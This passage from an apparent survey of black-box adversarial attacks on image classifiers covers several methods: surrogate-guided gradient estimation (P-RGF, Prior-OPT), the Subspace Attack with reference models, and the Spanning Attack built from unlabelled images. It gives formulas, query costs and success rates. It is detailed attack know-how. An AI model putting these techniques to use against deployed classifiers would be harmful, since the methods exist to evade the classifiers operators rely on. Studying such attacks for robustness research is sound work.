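A surrogate gradient with α = 0.1 is almost perpendicular to the target's gradient, yet it is as accurate as an estimate from about 1,520 random queries, or about 30 steps at 50 queries per step. When λ* reaches 1, the surrogate gradient is as accurate as an estimate from about 99 queries, roughly twice the 50 that the attack saves by relying on it.

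These figures apply to one gradient estimate and overstate the surrogate's value over a whole attack. Random errors partly cancel over many steps, but a surrogate's error probably changes much less from step to step. If so, the attack keeps moving in some of the same wrong directions.

### Estimating the agreement between the two gradients

The attacker does not know α = (v·g)/‖g‖, because it depends on the target's gradient g. The numerator is the slope of the loss along v, which the attacker can estimate with one query in addition to the score for the unchanged image. If this slope is negative, the attacker reverses v.

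The length ‖g‖ is harder to measure, but it is a single number and needs far fewer queries than the gradient itself. The squared slope along a random direction averages ‖g‖²/D. With slopes s₁ to s_S along S random directions, the attacker can therefore estimate the length as

‖g‖ ≈ √[(D/S) · (s₁² + … + s_S²)]

Suppose the slope along v is 0.05 and the root mean square of ten random slopes is 0.0013. The estimated length is then 0.0013 × √150,528, or about 0.50, and α is about 0.1.

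Cheng and colleagues use S = 10, which gives a typical error in the length of about 22% if the slopes are roughly normally distributed. This error hardly matters for a surrogate with α = 0.1, which is far above the limit of 0.026, but it can change the decision for a surrogate whose α is near the limit.

The NeurIPS reviewer objected that the authors had not explained when and how often they estimate α, which affects the number of queries. The published paper states that the attack measures the length of the gradient only every tenth step, because it usually changes slowly. When λ* is 1, a step then takes about three queries on average: one for the current image, one along v, and one for the length, which takes ten queries every tenth step. A step of RGF with 50 directions takes 51 queries.

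### Results on ImageNet

The experiments used 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and a ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The attacks were untargeted, with at most 10,000 queries per image and an ℓ2 limit of √(0.001·D). For a 224 × 224 image, the limit is 12.3, equivalent to changing every value by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell of the table gives the success rate and the mean number of queries per success. "Tiled" versions draw their random directions from a grid of 50 × 50 tiles.

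| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 97.7%; 1,309 | 99.8%; 749 | 99.6%; 673 |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.5 | 96.5%; 1,119 | 97.8%; 710 | 98.7%; 635 |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.05 | 97.8%; 1,021 | 99.7%; 624 | 99.3%; 511 |
| P-RGF, λ* | 98.1%; 745 | 99.6%; 331 | 99.6%; 265 |
| RGF, tiled | 99.1%; 910 | 100.0%; 372 | 99.7%; 429 |
| P-RGF, λ*, tiled | 99.1%; 649 | 99.8%; 250 | 99.6%; 232 |

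With the optimal weight, the surrogate reduced the mean number of queries by 43% on Inception-v3, 56% on VGG-16 and 61% on ResNet-50. Success rates hardly changed, so the averages cover almost the same images. The reduction was largest for ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family of networks as the surrogate, but three targets are too few to establish a pattern.

The fixed weights saved far fewer queries, for two reasons. When the surrogate is good, a fixed weight of 0.5 gives nearly the same direction as the surrogate alone but still uses 50 queries per step to find it. When the surrogate is poor, the same weight pulls the estimate away from the better direction random queries would have found. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, a weight of 0.5 reduced the success rate on Inception-v3 from RGF's 94.4% to 85.4% without saving any queries. The optimal weight kept the success rate at 93.8% and reduced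 the mean number of queries from 1,565 to 979.

The weight also needs to change during an attack. Cheng and colleagues had full access to Inception-v3, so they could compare the surrogate's gradient with the true one throughout the attack. The two agreed best at the start and less as the attack went on, and the average λ* fell with that agreement. The combined estimate stayed closer to the true gradient than the surrogate's gradient did. A surrogate therefore saves queries mostly in the early steps and helps less with images that take many steps.

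Tiling alone produced much of the same saving. The surrogate saved 122 to 261 queries per image when tiling was already in use, and 408 to 564 without tiling. It saved less with tiling because 50 random directions capture more of the gradient in a space of 7,500 tile values than in one of 150,528. If tiling preserves half of the gradient's squared length, a surrogate with α = 0.1 provides as much information as about 150 tiled queries, compared with 1,520 untiled ones.

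Later attacks without surrogates may need fewer queries than P-RGF. Under the ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, tiled P-RGF needed 388 queries on ResNet-50, compared with 74 for the Square Attack in *Random Logit Scaling*. These figures come from separate experiments, but NES took almost the same number of queries in both, so the conditions were probably similar.

### Targets with defences

A surrogate can help more when the target's scores are unreliable. One of the defended targets alters each image at random before classifying it, so two queries with the same image can return different scores. This noise affects every finite difference but not the surrogate's gradient. On this target, P-RGF succeeded on 60.4% of images, compared with 19.5% for RGF, and used a mean of 2,153 queries instead of 3,259. For defended targets, P-RGF used a smoothed version of the surrogate's gradient, which transfers to them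 better.

The noise also affects the estimate of α by inflating the measured length of the gradient. This makes the surrogate look less accurate than it is, so the attack may have relied on it too little.

The gain varied greatly between defences. Against a target that compresses its input as a JPEG, the success rate rose from 41.5% to 61.4%. Against one that first removes noise with a trained network, it rose only from 50.3% to 51.4%. Tiling without a surrogate reached 83.7% against that target. Against the randomised target, tiling alone raised the rate to 54.9%, and tiling combined with the surrogate raised it to 82.3%.

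### The labelled data behind the surrogate

The query counts do not include what it took to train the surrogate. *Prior Guided RGF*, the code page for the paper, links to a ready-made ResNet-152 named "resnet_v2_152" but does not list its training data. The name matches a model in TF-Slim, a software library for image classification. According to Google Research, the pretrained ResNet, Inception and VGG models in that library were trained on ImageNet. The names of the target files also match TF-Slim models. The surrogate and the undefended targets were therefore almost certainly trained on the same labelled images and the same 1,000 classes.

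In the survey's terms, this is complete overlap. ImageNet's training set contains about 1.28 million labelled images. Labelling each one three times would cost about $46,000 at the lowest crowd-work rate given earlier. P-RGF without tiling saved 408 to 564 queries per image, or 61 to 85 cents at $1.50 per 1,000 queries. The attacker would need to attack 54,000 to 75,000 images before the savings covered the cost of the labels.

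An attacker targeting an ImageNet classifier doesn't have to train a surrogate, because pretrained models are free to download. Training one becomes necessary when the target's classes have no public labelled dataset. P-RGF's experiments use only one surrogate and never vary its training data, so they do not show how much of the reduction in queries would remain in that case. The Spanning Attack avoids the need for labelled data by taking its search directions from unlabelled images.

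### Averaging instead of tilting

Dong, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior*, the extended journal version, give equal prominence to a second method that the 2019 paper had placed in an appendix. It makes an ordinary RGF estimate, scales it to length 1 and averages it with the surrogate's gradient:

ĝ = μ·v + (1 − μ)·ĝ_RGF

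If β is the expected cosine similarity of the RGF estimate with the true gradient, the best weight is approximately

μ* ≈ α / (α + β)

Each direction is weighted in proportion to its accuracy. Because a random estimate is nearly perpendicular to v, the combined estimate has a squared cosine similarity of about α² + β². For α = 0.02 and 50 random directions, this gives a cosine similarity of 0.027, compared with 0.022 for tilted directions. Tilting is less efficient because it uses part of every query to test v, although the attacker already knows the slope along v from estimating α.

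With averaging, the attack also skips the queries when the surrogate is good enough. The cut-off in the 2019 experiments corresponds to an α of about 0.013 for a 224 × 224 image, half the value at which P-RGF uses the surrogate alone. The attack therefore saves 50 queries but follows a less accurate direction.

On undefended targets, the two methods performed almost equally. Averaging needed 735, 320 and 250 queries, while P-RGF needed 745, 331 and 265. The difference was larger on defended targets. On the randomised one, averaging had a success rate of 72.8%, compared with 60.4% for P-RGF. When both methods used tiling, P-RGF did better, reaching 82.3% compared with 77.4% for averaging.

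Dong and colleagues also extend the approach to several surrogates. They project the target's gradient onto the space that the surrogates' gradients span, which gives a single, better direction to use as v.

Other attacks take more than a gradient from their surrogates. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes two examples. CGAttack models the distribution of adversarial perturbations, carries over some of its learned parameters and adjusts the rest by querying the target. DifAttack trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, on pairs of clean and adversarial images. It then searches only the part of the compressed representation that makes an image adversarial.

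### Several surrogates when only hard labels are available

P-RGF needs scores to measure slopes, but an attacker who sees only hard labels can measure distances instead. Let R(θ) be the distance from the original image to the nearest misclassified point in direction θ. The attacker can find R(θ) by binary search, then look for the direction in which it is smallest. R is smooth enough to have a gradient, but computing each value takes many queries.

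Sign-OPT, a 2020 attack, uses fewer queries by testing only whether R rises or falls. The attacker changes the direction slightly and queries the image at the old distance. If the target still predicts the true class, the boundary is farther away in the new direction; otherwise it is nearer or equally far. This takes one query per test direction but gives only the sign of each slope. With 50 directions, the estimate captures about 64% of the share that exact slopes would.

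Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, add surrogates to this search. A surrogate's R comes from a binary search, so they cannot differentiate it directly. They prove that the gradient of R is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's margin at the point where the ray crosses the surrogate's boundary. The attacker can compute the margin's gradient without querying the target.

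The simpler of their two attacks, Prior-Sign-OPT, treats the surrogate's gradient as one more test direction and uses only the sign of the slope in that direction. It therefore makes poor use of a good surrogate. Even if the surrogate's gradient were exactly right, each of the other 49 of the 50 directions would get the same weight, and the estimate's cosine similarity to the true gradient would be only 1/√50, or about 0.14.

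Prior-OPT gives surrogates their proper weight in three steps:

1. Make the surrogates' gradients and the random directions perpendicular to one another.
2. Combine the random directions into a single vector, using one query for the sign of each slope.
3. Measure the slopes along this vector and along each surrogate's direction by binary search, and use them as weights.

Only a few directions therefore need the expensive binary search. With s surrogates and q directions in total, the expected squared cosine similarity of the estimate is

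Σα_i² + (1 − Σα_i²) · [2(q − s − 1)/π + 1] / (D − s)

where α_i belongs to the i-th surrogate after step 1. The squared similarities add up, so two surrogates that each contribute 0.1 give about 0.14. A surrogate that repeats what the others already supply adds nothing.

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the mean ℓ2 size of the perturbation after 5,000 queries in untargeted attacks. Swin Transformer and GC ViT are vision transformers, while the ResNets are convolutional networks.

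| Surrogates | ResNet-101 | Swin Transformer | GC ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Sign-OPT) | 8.98 | 20.69 | 14.76 |
| 1 | 2.84 | 16.54 | 11.54 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 7.29 | 6.09 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 5.17 | 4.70 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 3.78 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 3.49 | 2.92 |

A single ResNet-50 surrogate reduced the perturbation by 68% on ResNet-101 but only by 20% on Swin Transformer. Adding ConViT, a vision transformer, reduced the perturbation on Swin by a further 56%. The type of surrogate seems to matter more than the number of surrogates. Against ViT, another transformer, the ResNet-50 alone left a perturbation of 8.8 after 5,000 queries, slightly larger than the 8.6 that Sign-OPT left without any surrogate. Adding ConViT lowered it to 4.9.

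After 1,000 queries against ViT, Prior-OPT was behind SQBA, an earlier attack that sets the surrogate's weight by rule of thumb. SQBA had reached a mean of 12.9 with ConViT alone, while Prior-OPT had reached 26.5 with both surrogates. After 5,000 queries, Prior-OPT was ahead.

Surrogates were least reliable in targeted attacks. After 20,000 queries against ViT, the mean perturbation was 12.7 for Prior-OPT with two surrogates, 8.3 for Sign-OPT with none, and 7.5 for Prior-Sign-OPT with two. A ray that leads to the chosen class on the target model may not do so on a surrogate. The attack then computes the surrogate's gradient for another wrong class that it finds along the ray, which probably explains part of Prior-OPT's larger perturbation.

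## Reference models trained on a small labelled set: the Subspace Attack

*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) uses a surrogate trained on as few as 2,000 labelled images, whereas P-RGF's was almost certainly trained on about 1.28 million. A network trained on so little data makes many mistakes, so the attack uses it only as a reference model. It takes a candidate direction from the model's gradient, then uses two queries to the target to determine how far and which way to move along it.

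### Two preliminary tests

Yan and colleagues first examined how much of the input space an attack has to search. They attacked a wide residual network (WRN) trained on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 images and at most 2,000 queries per image. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels). For each image, they drew m random orthogonal directions and restricted the bandit attack to combinations of them. Above m = 500, the failure rate and the query counts barely changed. At m = 2,000, about 10% of the attacks failed, roughly as many as in the full space.

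They took this as evidence that the problem has fewer dimensions than the image has values. However, the share formula for random directions predicts nearly the same result even if the problem has no such structure. A random subspace with m dimensions contains on average m/3,072 of the gradient's squared length, and q random tests inside it capture q/(m + q − 1) of that part. With 100 tests, the attacker captures 2.7% of the squared length in a 500-dimensional subspace and 3.2% in the full space. A smaller subspace contains less of the gradient, but the tests capture a larger share of what it contains, and these two effects nearly cancel as long as q is small compared with m.

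The second test replaced the random directions with the gradients of up to nine reference models: AlexNet, four VGG networks and four ResNets. Yan and colleagues projected the WRN's true gradient, scaled to length 1, onto the space that the reference gradients span. The residual is the squared length of the part that no combination of the reference gradients can reproduce. Nine random directions would leave an average residual of 1 − 9/3,072, or 0.997.

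The reference gradients left clearly smaller residuals, and attacks confined to their span failed less often. But the published plot shows residuals on a scale from 0.86 to 1, so most of the gradient lay outside the span. If the gradients of nine models accounted for 14% of the true gradient's squared length, their best combination, which takes queries to find, would have a cosine similarity of about 0.37 with the true gradient.

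The conference proceedings version of *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang) adds a comparison between two ways of using the nine models. The attacker can compute their gradients once, on the original image, or recompute them at every step. Recomputing them led to far fewer failures, because it supplies new directions as the image changes and so does not confine the search to one nine-dimensional space.

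In the NeurIPS reviews of *Subspace Attack* (2019), one reviewer found both the first test and the word "subspace" a little misleading, because the test fixes its directions in advance while the final attack changes them constantly. The same reviewer asked for the cosine similarity between reference and target gradients. The residuals come close to providing this, but only for groups of models and on unaltered images.

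### One reference gradient and two queries per step

The attack keeps the framework of the bandit attack, including its running guess v of the gradient, but takes its test directions from the reference models instead of drawing them at random. With L as the loss that the attacker wants to raise, here the margin with its sign reversed, each step works as follows:

1. Pick one reference model at random.
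2. Compute the gradient u of that model's loss at the current image x, with part of the network switched off at random (dropout).
3. Form v + τu and v − τu, where τ is a small constant, and scale both to length 1. Call the results v₊ and v₋.
4. Query the target at x + δv₊ and x + δv₋.
5. Update the guess: v ← v + η_v · [L(x + δv₊) − L(x + δv₋)] / (τδ) · u
6. Shift every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction of the sign of v, and clip the image back to the perturbation limit.

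The fixed amount is 1/255 on CIFAR-10, where the limit is 8/255, so an image needs at least eight steps, or 16 queries, to reach it. On ImageNet, the fixed amount is 0.01 and the limit is 0.05.

Picking one reference model per step takes less computation than computing the gradients of all of them and testing a random combination. With five models, the random combination took a mean of 389 queries on the WRN, compared with 392 for the single-model version, and both failed on 0.3% of images.

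### Why a weak model can still help

The Subspace Attack measures how a reference model's direction affects the target before following it, which a pure transfer attack does not do. In the two-pixel classifier from earlier, the margin at the image (0.6, 0.5) is 0.3 and falls fastest along (−0.6, 0.8). If the reference model is very poor, it might give the direction (0.8, −0.6), which has a cosine similarity of −0.96 with the best one. With v still at zero and a test step of 0.01, the two queries return margins of 0.348 along this direction and 0.252 along its reverse. Because the reverse gives the lower margin, v moves along (−0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine similarity of +0.96 with the best direction.

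A reference gradient nearly opposite to the true one is therefore as useful as one that nearly matches it. The worst reference gradient is perpendicular to the true one, because the two queries then return almost the same score and v hardly changes.

Once v is no longer zero, the attack uses the two queries to compare tilting v towards u with tilting it away. If v already contains too much of u, the update removes some of it. The attack can therefore correct earlier errors in v as well as wrong directions from the reference models.

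The usefulness of a reference gradient therefore depends on the square of its cosine similarity to the true gradient. With a similarity of 0.1, one test captures 1% of the true gradient's squared length, as much as about 31 random directions on CIFAR-10. A model can misclassify many images and still reach that level. But a single weak model helps a great deal at first and much less later, because testing the same direction again adds little, whereas each new random direction captures slightly more of the gradient.

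Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a simpler attack, SWITCH, on the same correction of the sign. It takes a step along the surrogate's gradient and queries the result. If the target's loss has fallen, it also queries a step in the opposite direction and keeps the better of the two. Reversing works when the loss is close to linear over the step:

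L(x + ηu) ≈ L(x) + η · (u·∇L)

If the second term is negative, changing the sign of u makes it positive. When the slope is very small or the step is large, curvature can outweigh the slope, and the loss may fall in both directions. SWITCH then takes the direction in which the loss falls less. An extended version instead estimates the gradient with ordinary RGF, using about 50 queries, and follows that estimate. The Subspace Attack uses a two-sided difference, in which curvature largely cancels, so the sign is more reliable. However, the attack does not check whether the step it then takes along v raises the loss.

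### Dropout as exploration

Queries can correct the weight given to a direction, but they cannot recover a part of the gradient that is missing from every reference model's gradient. More models would supply more directions, but each needs training. Yan and colleagues found that adding random directions instead did not help much.

The Subspace Attack instead uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network and is normally used during training to prevent overfitting. The attacker applies it to a trained reference model each time the model's gradient is needed, and in ResNets also skips whole blocks of layers. Each thinned-out network still makes reasonable predictions, so its gradient is informative. That gradient also differs from the full network's, so one model can supply many directions.

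The dropout rate, or share of units switched off, starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point per step to a maximum of 50%. Early steps therefore use nearly intact models, whose gradients should be the most accurate. The rate reaches its maximum after 45 steps, or 90 queries, so strong dropout mainly affects images on which the early steps fail.

### How the number of labelled images changes the result

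The main CIFAR-10 experiments used AlexNet and four VGG networks, with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers, as reference models. Yan and colleagues trained them from scratch on each of three labelled sets and attacked the WRN with at most 10,000 queries per image. The first set was CIFAR-10.1, which has 2,000 images. The second added 8,000 images from CIFAR-10's official test set that were not under attack. The third was CIFAR-10's training set, on which the target had also been trained.

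Means and medians in the table cover successful attacks only. The last column combines them with the failures, counting each failure as 10,000 queries.

| Labelled images | Maximum dropout | Mean queries | Median queries | Failures | Mean with failures at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | None | 519 | 48 | 9.6% | 1,429 |
| 2,000 | 20% | 380 | 62 | 0.9% | 467 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 392 | 60 | 0.3% | 421 |
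| 10,000 | None | 239 | 16 | 3.2% | 551 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 174 | 20 | 0.7% | 243 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 212 | 22 | 0.3% | 241 |
| 50,000 | None | 59 | 12 | 1.4% | 198 |
| 50,000 | 20% | 77 | 14 | 0.2% | 97 |
| 50,000 | 50% | 111 | 14 | 0.2% | 131 |

Without dropout, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 50,000 images cut the mean number of queries by 89% and the failure rate by 85%. With dropout of up to 50%, the mean still fell by 72%, but the failure rate was already so low with 2,000 images that more data could hardly improve it. Dropout therefore compensates for a small training set much better in the failure rate than in the number of queries.

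Dropout gives the attack more varied directions but moves each gradient away from the model's best guess. This helps when that guess is bad, but the attack needs more queries when it is good. With dropout, the models trained on 2,000 images had a lower mean query count and far fewer failures. For the models trained on 50,000 images, dropout reduced failures from 1.4% to 0.2% but nearly doubled the mean query count.

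Part of that increase comes from harder images, which count towards the mean only once dropout makes the attack succeed. These additional successes make up 1.2% of the images, and would account for the whole rise from 59 to 111 queries if each took about 4,400. Increasing dropout from 20% to 50% probably did slow the attack, because the mean rose from 77 to 111 while the failure rate stayed at 0.2%. If an attacker uses all 10,000 queries before giving up on an image, some dropout reduced the average number of queries, including those used on failed images, at every data size.

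The medians are much lower than the means because some images are much harder to attack than most. With the 50,000-image models and no dropout, half of the successful attacks took six steps or fewer, too few for the image to reach the perturbation limit.

The image sets differ in source as well as size, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of size. The first 2,000 images come from outside CIFAR-10, the 8,000 added to them come from CIFAR-10, and the set of 50,000 is the target model's training set. Some of the drop from 239 queries to 59 may be due to training the reference models on the same images as the target. A test with 50,000 different images would show how much, but the paper does not include one.

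Yan and colleagues attribute the gain to reference models that generalise better to images outside their training set, but neither version of the paper reports how accurate those models are. *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) offers a rough guide. Its baseline, a 13-layer convolutional network, misclassified 33.9% of CIFAR-10 test images after training on 2,000 labelled images, 20.7% after 4,000 and 5.8% after 50,000. The networks and training methods differ, and those 2,000 images came from CIFAR-10 itself, but the figures suggest that the weakest reference models were right about two thirds of the time, compared with 96% for the WRN.

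### One reference model or five

All five models learn from the same images, so training more of them takes computing time but no additional labels. It also brings little benefit. With CIFAR-10.1 as the training set and dropout of up to 50%, the results on the WRN were:

| Reference models | Mean queries | Median queries | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 400 | 78 | 0.6% |
| VGG-19, VGG-16, VGG-13 | 395 | 71 | 0.4% |
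| All four VGG networks and AlexNet | 392 | 60 | 0.3% |

Four more models lowered the mean by 2% and the median by 23%. The failure rates differ by about three images in 1,000, which could be chance. Dropout probably supplies much of the variety that additional models would bring. The models were also similar, since they were all convolutional networks trained on the same 2,000 images. In the hard-label attacks of Ma and colleagues, the large gains came from adding a different type of network.

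### Comparison with the bandit attack

The Subspace Attack differs from the bandit attack mainly in its test directions, so comparing the two shows what the reference models contribute. The CIFAR-10 targets are the WRN, GDAS (an architecture found by automated search) and a 272-layer PyramidNet, the most accurate of the three with an error rate of 1.56%. Each cell gives the mean and median number of queries and the failure rate for untargeted attacks under an ℓ∞ limit.

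| Dataset and target | Bandit attack | Subspace Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN | 713; 266; 1.2% | 392; 60; 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, GDAS | 373; 128; 0.0% | 250; 58; 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | 1,160; 610; 1.2% | 555; 184; 0.7% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 887; 222; 4.2% | 462; 96; 1.1% |
| ImageNet, PNAS-Net | 1,437; 552; 12.1% | 680; 160; 4.2% |
| ImageNet, SENet | 1,055; 300; 6.4% | 456; 66; 1.9% |

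The reference models cut the mean number of queries by 33% to 57% and the median by 55% to 78%. They therefore saved the largest share of queries on images that were easy to attack, much as P-RGF's surrogate helped most in the early steps. They also saved queries on targets whose structure is very different from their own.

The result on the WRN depended on dropout. Without it, the Subspace Attack with reference models trained on 2,000 images still averaged fewer queries per successful attack (519) than the bandit attack, but it failed on 9.6% of images, compared with 1.2% for the bandit attack. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the Subspace Attack without dropout averages 1,429 queries per image and the bandit attack 824.

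Targeted attacks improved less than untargeted ones. With a cap of 50,000 queries, the mean query count on the WRN fell from 5,003 to 4,360 and the failure rate from 6.3% to 4.4%. Across the three CIFAR-10 target models, mean query counts fell by 13% to 28%, though the median on the WRN fell by more than half.

The attack also worked on an Inception-v3 hardened by training on adversarial examples from other models, even though the reference models had ordinary training. It needed an average of 607 queries, compared with 931 for the bandit attack, and its failure rate was 2.6%, compared with 3.2%. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) also found an adversarially trained Inception-v3 vulnerable to several attacks that use surrogates and scores, in tests with four surrogates and 800 images.

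A second NeurIPS reviewer considered the main comparison unfair because the bandit attack has no data, while the Subspace Attack starts with trained models. The reviewer proposed counting each training image as one query and spreading the total over the images attacked. For 2,000 training images and 1,000 attacks, this adds two queries per attack, compared with the 321 saved on the WRN. By the same count, the total queries saved exceed the 2,000 added for training from the seventh attacked image on.

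The meta-review, also published by NeurIPS, asked for a discussion of these training costs, particularly for ImageNet. The final paper does not provide one.

### The ImageNet run

For ImageNet, Yan and colleagues trained ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers on 75,000 labelled images, about 75 for each of the 1,000 classes and roughly 6% of the full training set. By the reviewer's count, the method breaks even after attacks on 177 images on Inception-v3, where each attack saved 425 queries. Another reviewer doubted that a real attacker would have so many suitable images.

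P-RGF, whose surrogate was trained on far more data, needed a mean of 979 queries on Inception-v3 under the same ℓ∞ limit and succeeded on 93.8% of images, while the Subspace Attack needed 462 and succeeded on 98.9%. This suggests that how an attack uses a surrogate's gradient can matter as much as the amount of data used to train the surrogate. It doesn't show that less training data is better, because the attacks differ in more than their surrogates and the figures come from separate experiments.

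The paper tests only one data size on ImageNet. How the attack would perform with 10,000 labelled images, or ten per class, remains unknown.

### How "inadequate" the auxiliary data were

Yan and colleagues describe their auxiliary data as "small and inadequate" and as disjoint from the target's training set. They are right that CIFAR-10.1 is small and disjoint from that set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built CIFAR-10.1 for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* to test whether classifiers cope with new images. They removed every image that had a near-duplicate in CIFAR-10's training or test set.

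Recht and colleagues tried to make the new images resemble the old ones in every other respect. CIFAR-10 is a selection from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures sorted by keyword. They identified the keyword for every CIFAR-10 image and took the 25 most common ones for each class, which together cover more than 95% of the dataset. One of them then chose new pictures for the same keywords, following the original labelling instructions, and another removed unclear cases. The final selection matches the original proportions of the keywords, so "stealth bomber" is as common among the aeroplanes as it was in CIFAR-10.

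The new test set matches the original closely but not perfectly. VGG and ResNet classifiers that were about 93% accurate on the original were only about 85% accurate on the new one. In the terms of Suya, Suri and colleagues' survey, the new set is a small amount of very high-quality data, with the same ten classes, nearly the same source and carefully checked labels.

The ImageNet data were even closer to the target's. Of the 75,000 images, 45,000 came from ImageNet's official validation set, which also supplied the images under attack. The other 30,000 came from the three test sets that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, each with ten images per class. They drew all three from the same pool of photographs, so the sets may overlap and contain fewer than 30,000 distinct images. The photographs came from Flickr, which was also a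 source for ImageNet, and from a similar period. Crowd workers selected the images with nearly the same instructions as for ImageNet.

The sets differ mainly in how many workers had to agree that an image showed its class. Existing classifiers were on average about 12 percentage points less accurate on the set whose level of agreement was closest to that of the validation images than on the validation set itself. They were 2 points more accurate on the set with the highest agreement. Small choices in collecting images therefore change how hard the images are to classify, which makes it difficult for an attacker to know how well a collection matches the target's data.

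The experiments therefore show that an attacker can manage with few labelled images if those images closely resemble the target's training data. They do not test images from another source, with other classes or with unreliable labels. A NeurIPS reviewer asked what happens when the attacker does not know the data distribution. Such an attacker would probably rely on web searches, which give noisy data, and a set of only 2,000 images can tolerate few errors.

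## Unlabelled images and no surrogate: the Spanning Attack

An attacker with 1,000 unlabelled images cannot train a useful classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Spanning Attack* (Wang et al., 2020) uses such images without training any model. It takes the random test directions of an underlying query attack from combinations of the images instead of from the whole input space, and leaves the rest of that attack unchanged.

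Two earlier attacks also used unlabelled images to narrow the search. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes one, tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, that measures slopes along principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies most. For *AutoZOOM* (2018), Tu, Ting and colleagues trained an autoencoder on unlabelled images and searched its compressed representation for perturbations. They also tried enlarging a small pattern by interpolation, which needs no images and worked somewhat less well. In Cheng and colleagues' ImageNet tests, AutoZOOM averaged 2,065 queries on ResNet-50, about three times as many as plain RGF.

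### Directions made from images

The span of a set of images contains every pattern that the attacker can make by multiplying the images by positive or negative numbers and adding the results. The attack works as follows:

1. Treat each image as a list of D numbers and compute an orthonormal basis of the span. This is a set of perpendicular directions e₁ to e_M, each of length 1, that can be combined into the same patterns as the images.
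2. Whenever the underlying attack needs a random direction, draw M random numbers, use them as weights for e₁ to e_M, and scale the sum to length 1.
3. Continue the underlying attack as usual.

M equals the number of images unless some of them are combinations of others. Suppose images have three pixels and the attacker holds (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0.5). The first has length 1, so it serves as e₁. Subtracting it from the second leaves (0, 0, 0.5), which is scaled to length 1 to give e₂ = (0, 0, 1). If the target's gradient points along (1, 2, 2), the plane of e₁ and e₂ contains 98% of its squared length, whereas a randomly chosen plane would contain two thirds on average. A single test in a random direction captures an expected 49% of the gradient's squared length if the direction is drawn from this plane, and 33% if it is drawn from the full space.

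For 1,000 images of 224 × 224 pixels, the basis contains about 150 million numbers, or 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. The attacker computes it once, without queries, and can reuse it for every image and every target with the same input size.

### Two classifiers with a proof

Wang and colleagues motivate the attack by proving that, for two simple classifiers, the minimum adversarial perturbation (the shortest change that causes a misclassification) lies in the span of the training data.

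A nearest-neighbour classifier assigns an image the most common class among the K training images closest to it. To find out whether an altered image x + δ is closer to training image a or to training image b, it compares two squared distances:

‖x + δ − a‖² − ‖x + δ − b‖² = ‖x − a‖² − ‖x − b‖² − 2δ·(a − b)

The perturbation δ affects this difference only through its inner product with the vector a − b, which lies in the span. Any part of δ perpendicular to the span makes δ longer without changing any of these comparisons. The shortest successful perturbation therefore lies in the span.

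A linear support vector machine separates two classes by the sign of w·x, where w is a vector of weights. Training makes w a weighted sum of training images. The shortest way to change the sign is to move x along w or directly against it, so the minimum perturbation again lies in the span of those images.

These theorems are of little use for ImageNet. Its training set has about 1.28 million images, far more than the 150,528 values in each image, so the images probably span the whole input space. If they do, every perturbation lies in their span, and the theorems' conclusion is trivial. The theorems also do not cover the attacker's subspace, which comes from at most 1,000 other images.

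### Later results on neural networks

Wang and colleagues left open when the same property holds for neural networks. Finding the minimum perturbation for a neural network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Later work has answered the question for some small networks, and the answer depends on how and for how long they are trained.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. ReLU units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Once the network classifies all training examples correctly, its weights approach a limiting direction in which each first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. If a network has exactly these weights, its output depends on an image only through the image's inner products with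 the weight vectors. The argument for nearest neighbours therefore also applies, and the minimum perturbation lies in the span of the training inputs.

Vardi and colleagues also construct a perturbation that fools such a network on every training example, provided the training set is small and its inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. The perturbation is proportional to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to its class. An attacker with the labelled training set could compute its direction without any queries. An attacker without the labels would know only that the direction lies in the span of the training inputs, and would have to search for it.

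In contrast, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show that networks can also be vulnerable in directions perpendicular to all their training data. Every training update to a first-layer weight vector is a combination of training inputs. Training therefore never changes the part of the vector perpendicular to the data, which keeps its random starting value. With standard starting weights, the part of the gradient outside the data's subspace has, with high probability, a length of at least

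√(kℓ / 2mD)

where k of the m hidden units are active and ℓ of the D dimensions lie outside the subspace. If half the units are active and nearly all dimensions lie outside, this is about 0.5. Under further conditions, Melamed and colleagues prove that a small perturbation entirely outside the subspace changes the prediction.

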